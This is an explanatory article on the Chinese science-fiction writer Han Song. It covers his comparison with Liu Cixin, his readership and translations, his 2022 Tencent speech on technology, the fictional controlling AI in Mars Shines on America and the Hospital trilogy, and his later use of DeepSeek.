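Song argues that Han and Liu both try to represent what people cannot see but look for it in different places, a more revealing comparison than the labels "hard" and "soft". Han looks beneath everyday life in China. In his 2002 story "Fear of Seeing", a baby is born with ten eyes in its forehead. A scientist connects its brain to a screen, and the parents, who expect to see their bedroom, see only drifting grey fog. The scientist concludes that the fog is how the world really looks. The parents wonder whether their new flat and their jobs are illusions, and who produces them.

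Liu's hidden world is the cosmos, which he describes with great precision. Near the end of his *Three-Body* trilogy, an alien weapon that looks like a slip of paper collapses the solar system into two dimensions. Every atom falls into its place in an immense flat picture, and three survivors on Pluto watch snowflakes the size of the Moon. Liu's readers come away feeling that the universe is vast but that a mind can describe it, whereas in Han's *Subway* every explanation leads to another illusion.

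Liu has praised Han's science fiction as "three-dimensional", implying that other people's is flatter. The description fits Song's view that the great majority of Liu's fiction shows a certain indifference to politics, because Han adds a layer of present-day politics that Liu mostly leaves out.

### Why more people read Liu

Kun reported in 2011 that Liu's trilogy had already sold 300,000 copies, and that his only public signing drew such a large crowd that it had to close early. No comparable figures are available for Han. The most obvious reason for the gap is that Han's books are difficult, but he has also published much less of what he writes, only 20 per cent according to Kun.

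Liu and Han also took opposite approaches to the market. Before Liu first submitted work to *Science Fiction World*, he studied what the magazine liked and adjusted his stories to suit it. He sent five of them to two editorial offices so that no single editor's taste would decide, and all five were published. Han had carried on as before when the same magazine told him he was on the wrong road.

Translation then widened the gap. Ken Liu's English version of *The Three-Body Problem* came out in 2014 and the next year became the first translated novel to win the Hugo for best novel. Song told The Wire China that the prize made Liu Cixin a national hero, and that even China's leaders began to praise science fiction.

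Han was translated into English earlier, but only in short pieces. The Science Fiction Awards Database lists "The Wheel of Samsara" in an anthology of 2009, followed by "Two Small Birds" in 2016 and four more stories in two anthologies of 2018 and 2019. One of the four, "Submarines", also appeared in a "year's best" collection in 2020. "All the Water in the World", which is probably "Waters Under Heaven" under another title, appeared in June 2011 in the English supplement of the Chinese magazine *Chutzpah*. His work has also been translated into French, Italian and Japanese. The *Hospital* trilogy is available in English, but apparently *Red Ocean* and *Subway* are not, so English-language readers cannot easily judge the books on which his reputation in China rests. Wang, too, has far fewer foreign readers than Liu, although his novella "Seeds of Mercury" was a Hugo finalist in 2024, the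 same year as Han's story.

Some people nevertheless consider Han the more important writer. The Los Angeles Times called him "China's premier science-fiction writer" in March 2012. This is weak evidence, since Liu was already the bestseller in China and the paper was writing about subversive politics, which is Han's subject. Paper Republic's statement that younger writers regularly cite him as an influence is stronger evidence. Song ranks Han and Liu as perhaps the two most important science-fiction writers in China today, and warns that treating Liu as the genre's only hero hides its darker and more complex side.

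Liu has done far more for the genre, giving it a mass readership in China and a place in world literature, but Han is arguably the better writer about contemporary China. "The Last Train" tells a reader more about how the boom years felt to someone who distrusted them than Liu's fiction about the end of the solar system does.

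## What has he said about technology and artificial intelligence?

In his 1990s essays, Han complained that China was too unimaginative to invent much. By 2022 he also worried that invention was getting out of control, a fear he had expressed much earlier in his novels.

### Why China had no Bill Gates

In his 1999 polemic *Manifesto for the Imagination*, Han argues that China "will not produce a Bill Gates" unless the public supports and accepts imaginative fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which quotes the line, translates the title as "A Declaration of the Power of the Imagination".

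The prediction now looks wrong. Tencent, now one of the world's largest internet companies, was about a year old when the book came out, and its founder became a multibillionaire. Han could answer that science fiction also became more popular in those years, but it is hard to say what caused what.

In "Chinese Science Fiction: A Response to Modernization", a 2013 essay for the American journal *Science Fiction Studies*, he treats science and modernity as things that came to China from outside. He compares them to alien beings, and thinks the Chinese can get along with them only by turning into monsters themselves. The genre's early history partly supports this view. He told Blair (2017), in *The force behind an ascending star*, that many of the first Chinese science-fiction stories simply imagined how China would become a very strong country. *Social criticism in Han Song's science fiction*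 (Tempelaar, 2018) describes one example, a 1902 novel by the reformer Liang Qichao in which China is the most developed country in the world by 1962.

Han's essay works better as an account of how modernisation felt than as a history of science in China. By 2013, Chinese scientists had been doing modern science for generations. Han first read about it in the magazines his father brought home, and he seems to have been delighted.

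### The speech at Tencent

In January 2022 Han spoke at an event on "technology for good" that Tencent's research institute helped host. The theme explains why he keeps returning to benevolence in the published English text, *Reality has become increasingly science fiction-like*. The translation is rough in places (Arthur C. Clarke appears as "Sir Arthur Charles"), so arguments about his views should not depend on its exact wording.

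Han began by wondering why anyone at such an event wanted to hear about science fiction. He suggested that people might have run out of things to talk about, as with the metaverse, the shared virtual world that technology companies were promoting that winter. More seriously, he said that reality had come to resemble science fiction, with robots greeting hotel guests and the pandemic turning everyone into a potential patient. He connected this with the Anthropocene, a proposed geological era in which humans shape the Earth more than nature does. Within the last hundred years, he said, people had for the first time made the means to destroy themselves and the planet.

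He then said that science fiction is useful because it invents concepts, marvels and whole worlds that businesses hurry to turn into money. He recommended two laboratories, one for technology and one for ideas. He also said that rural teenagers lag behind urban ones in both dreams and knowledge. This is roughly the 1999 argument without the attack on the state. He overstates it when he says that the inventions of modern life originated in science fiction, because his examples, such as mobile phones and the internet, show at most that writers imagined them first.

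The rest of the speech is more cautious. Han lists five features of the "science fiction era": delay, uncertainty, incompleteness, fragility and transience.

His best argument is that predictions often come true late, if at all, which he calls delay. People once expected to travel freely around the solar system by the start of this century. He said that a world full of intelligent robots was still far off, and that for years to come people would care more about physical survival than about virtual life. He therefore advised his audience to be careful with dreams, especially loudly advertised ones, and said that it can be kind to go slowly or do nothing. This was bold advice to give a technology company during the metaverse boom, which soon passed. His remark about robots has aged less well, at least regarding their intelligence, because ChatGPT came out ten months later.

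His evidence for the next two features, uncertainty and incompleteness, comes from fiction. Uncertainty means that a small fault can bring down a whole system, as in *Jurassic Park*. Incompleteness means that what people don't know will always far exceed what they know, however much data they collect. He cites the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which baffles everybody by calculating that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42. Both points may well be right, but fictional examples can only illustrate them. He also suggests, more originally, that whoever has more information may be in more danger, because others will see them as a threat. He doesn't argue for this, although he may have grounds for it after thirty years at an agency that writes confidential bulletins.

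Han supports his claim that technology is fragile with a real example: in tests, hackers easily broke into the control systems of smart cars. He expects the same problem with drones and medical equipment. He also says that machines are becoming more like humans and humans more like machines, so people should always stay humble and alert. He calls technology transient because products, companies and entire industries last for less and less time, and he argues that dealing with a technology's after-effects can therefore matter more than creating a new one. This is sensible advice, but he gives no figures to show that lifespans are getting shorter.

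Han goes much further at the end of the speech, where he says he suspects that the future has become a form of life that ignores human schedules. He says technology is also turning into independent life, breaking free of human manipulation and learning to evolve by itself. Human survival, he adds, may depend on whether technology and the future can be kind to each other. He has given no evidence for these claims, and it is hard to think what the evidence would be, so they are best read as images like those in his stories. They also seem at odds with what he says about delay, since a technology that keeps arriving late doesn't sound like one that is escaping human control. Perhaps he means that the futures people plan come late while the ones nobody planned come early. That reading fits his examples of holidays in space, which never came, and masks, which appeared overnight.

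Han does not appear to have taken a position on AI regulation, or on AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under control. He came closest when he advised going slowly, but he was appealing to a company's good intentions rather than asking for a law.

### The machine that runs China

Han had imagined an independent technology more than twenty years earlier in *Mars Shines on America*, his novel about Chinese supremacy in 2066. The title alludes to *Red Star over China*, Edgar Snow's 1937 report on the rise of Mao's communists, so some critics call the novel *Red Star over America*. Han wrote it in 1998 and 1999 and published it in 2000. Tempelaar's detailed account of the plot uses the revised 2012 edition. The assumption that the first edition described AI in the same way rests on Han's word that he changed little.

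In the novel, an artificial intelligence called Armando manages every part of Chinese society. It has become conscious and merged with the internet, and people spend most of their lives inside it, in a virtual world. The narrator, sixteen-year-old Tang Long, came out of a test tube, and the government assigned him parents. Armando has decided from his DNA that his sole purpose is to play the board game Go. There is no crime or divorce. People live to 120 and then choose euthanasia so they won't burden the nation. Tang believes that only people whose lives have no meaning ask about the meaning of life.

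Tang regards this country as a paradise, but Han gives readers reasons to doubt him, such as Tang being a trillionaire in a supposedly collectivist society. Tempelaar thinks Han may be using satire to criticise the Chinese government's desire for complete control, while the chaos in America satisfies the nationalist side of the book. In an essay on Chinese utopias and dystopias, Song (2021) identifies three dreams that new-wave writers turn into nightmares: China's rise, its high-speed development, and a technological paradise for "posthumans", people whom technology has remade. *Mars Shines on America* contains all three, and Armando connects them.

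Tang travels to New York with a team of thirty for the world Go championship at the World Trade Center. A dam breaks and floods the city, Armando malfunctions, and terrorists blow up the building. A gang of Asian-American orphans picks Tang up in a boat. Their leader, Suzuki, can still reach what is left of Armando through a chip in his head. He holds press conferences to inform the others, presumably a joke about Xinhua, where Han works. The gang is looking for the Spirit Staff, a device that predicts the future, but nobody can make it work when they find it. They suspect that it needs Armando, or that it is a fake.

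Tang escapes and heads west with Newman, a young Australian with a bionic kangaroo tail. The tail gives Newman his skill at Go and stores the complete history of the United States, which Americans pay to relive. For a while they stay with a descendant of Bill Gates who lives alone in the mountains, in a place he calls Utopia Village. Han wrote in his 1999 polemic that China could not produce someone like Gates, whose only legacy to America in the novel is this hermit. When civil war breaks out, Tang loses his gift for Go and finds that he is good at killing and enjoys it.

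Jia Liyuan, the critic who coined *guimei Zhongguo*, connects this change with the machine. According to Tempelaar, Jia reads Go as an illusory form of warfare that stands for Armando's control and had suppressed the killer in Tang. If Jia is right, Armando had kept Tang peaceful without making him any better. The danger is how helpless people are without Armando, which never rebels or attacks anyone. Han made the same point at Tencent when he talked about small malfunctions and fragile systems.

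The novel is a weaker warning about dependence than this makes it sound. Everybody in China must have lost Armando too, yet Han says almost nothing about what happened to them. When Tang returns to Shanghai, the towers look out of date, which suggests to Tempelaar that China had been developing mainly in the virtual world. Then Tang starts to doubt that he ever went to America, and readers can no longer be sure he ever left Armando.

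Newman's opinions need similar care. He tells Tang that America fell apart after a "thought poison" entered people's nervous systems and destroyed their basic beliefs, at a time when Americans relied on Armando more than ever. This is a character's version of history, so it doesn't prove that Han expected machines to corrupt anyone's mind. But Newman may be closer to Han's own views on America's failings in general, since Tempelaar traces much of the novel's American chaos to the essays in *Behind the Demonization of China*.

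Han's picture of a contented population that lives online, under software that decides each person's purpose, is a better reason to call him farsighted than the prediction for which the book is best known abroad. The Los Angeles Times credited him with predicting the destruction of the Twin Towers a year before 11 September 2001. But terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, so it was an obvious target, and the attack in the book takes place 65 years after the real one, in the middle of a flood.

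### Everybody a patient

The *Hospital* trilogy (2016–2018) is about the management of bodies. On a business trip, Yang Wei drinks a free bottle of mineral water in his hotel room and gets a terrible stomach ache. The hotel staff take him to a hospital, where he goes from one department to the next without getting a diagnosis or permission to leave. The hospital turns out to extend far beyond its buildings. In the second book, *Exorcism*, he is on a hospital ship controlled by an artificial intelligence.

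*Exorcism* won a Xingyun Award in 2017. In a comment that Tempelaar translates, the jury explains that the Medicine Age of the first book has become a Medicine War in the second, and that artificial intelligence "can make everybody a patient". This resembles what Armando does to Tang, because people can't refuse the purpose Armando assigns them or the illness the hospital assigns them.

But in the first book, the hospital's staff and procedures are enough to trap Yang Wei without AI. The novelists Junot Díaz and Yan Lianke both endorsed *Hospital*. Díaz praised it for capturing "unrelenting institutional brutality", and Yan found in it Han's despair at humanity's attempts to treat and save itself. These were endorsements rather than reviews, but it is significant that neither mentioned machines. In the trilogy, as in *Mars Shines on America*, AI perfects a kind of control that people already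 wanted.

In the Tencent speech, Han recalled a line from *Hospital* about the whole world becoming a hospital, and said that the scene seemed to be coming true now that everybody had to take constant COVID tests. He said he had written the line ten years earlier, which would be about 2012, four years before the novel was published and well before the pandemic. He may have been rounding, but he has kept other manuscripts on his computer for years, so the date could be right.

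### Writing with machines

Han publicly sided with AI several years before he is known to have written with it. Chen Qiufan, one of the first Chinese novelists to work with AI, recalled the occasion in an August 2026 article about him in the magazine China Newsweek. It was a large symposium in 2018, organised by the Chinese Writers Association and the team behind Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, where participants discussed whether AI would replace human writers and write better than they did. According to Chen, Li Jingze and other literary figures stood firmly on the human side, while only Chen, Han and a few other science-fiction writers sided with the AI. Chen was recalling the event eight years later and did not repeat what Han had said, so Han's reasons are unknown.

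Two years after the symposium, Chen joined a team of students who trained a language model about the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a large quantity of science fiction. They added style filters that could mimic individual authors, including Liu Cixin and Han. According to China Newsweek, the model could more or less complete a simple story by itself. Han was probably easier to imitate than Liu because his stories depend less on plot, which a program can lose track of.

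Vivian Wang profiled Han in The New York Times on 27 May 2025, in "A Science Fiction Writer Wrestles With China's Rise, and His Own Decline". According to Wikipedia's summary of the article, Han began using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, after doctors diagnosed him with dementia. He was disheartened that it sometimes wrote better than he did, but he came to see it as a tool.

At the 2018 symposium, whether AI could write better than humans was a subject for debate. Seven years later, Han was comparing its sentences with his own. "Tool" is also a much more modest description than the independent life he had spoken of at Tencent, since a tool does what its user wants. He may have changed his mind after using the technology, or he may have been thinking about different things, since a chatbot can be useful to one writer even if technology as a whole is beyond anyone's control.

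Han has said little in public about who deserves credit for a text that a writer and a program produce together. Debate on the subject became heated in China in 2026, after the novelist Hao Jingfang told an interviewer that AI writing could account for as much as half of her new novel, a remark she later clarified. Chen told China Newsweek that the writers he knows of his own age and younger all use AI, and that the only difference is whether they admit it. He thinks authors should tell readers from the start how much of a work came from a machine. Han has admitted to using DeepSeek, but it isn't clear whether his published fiction contains any of its sentences.
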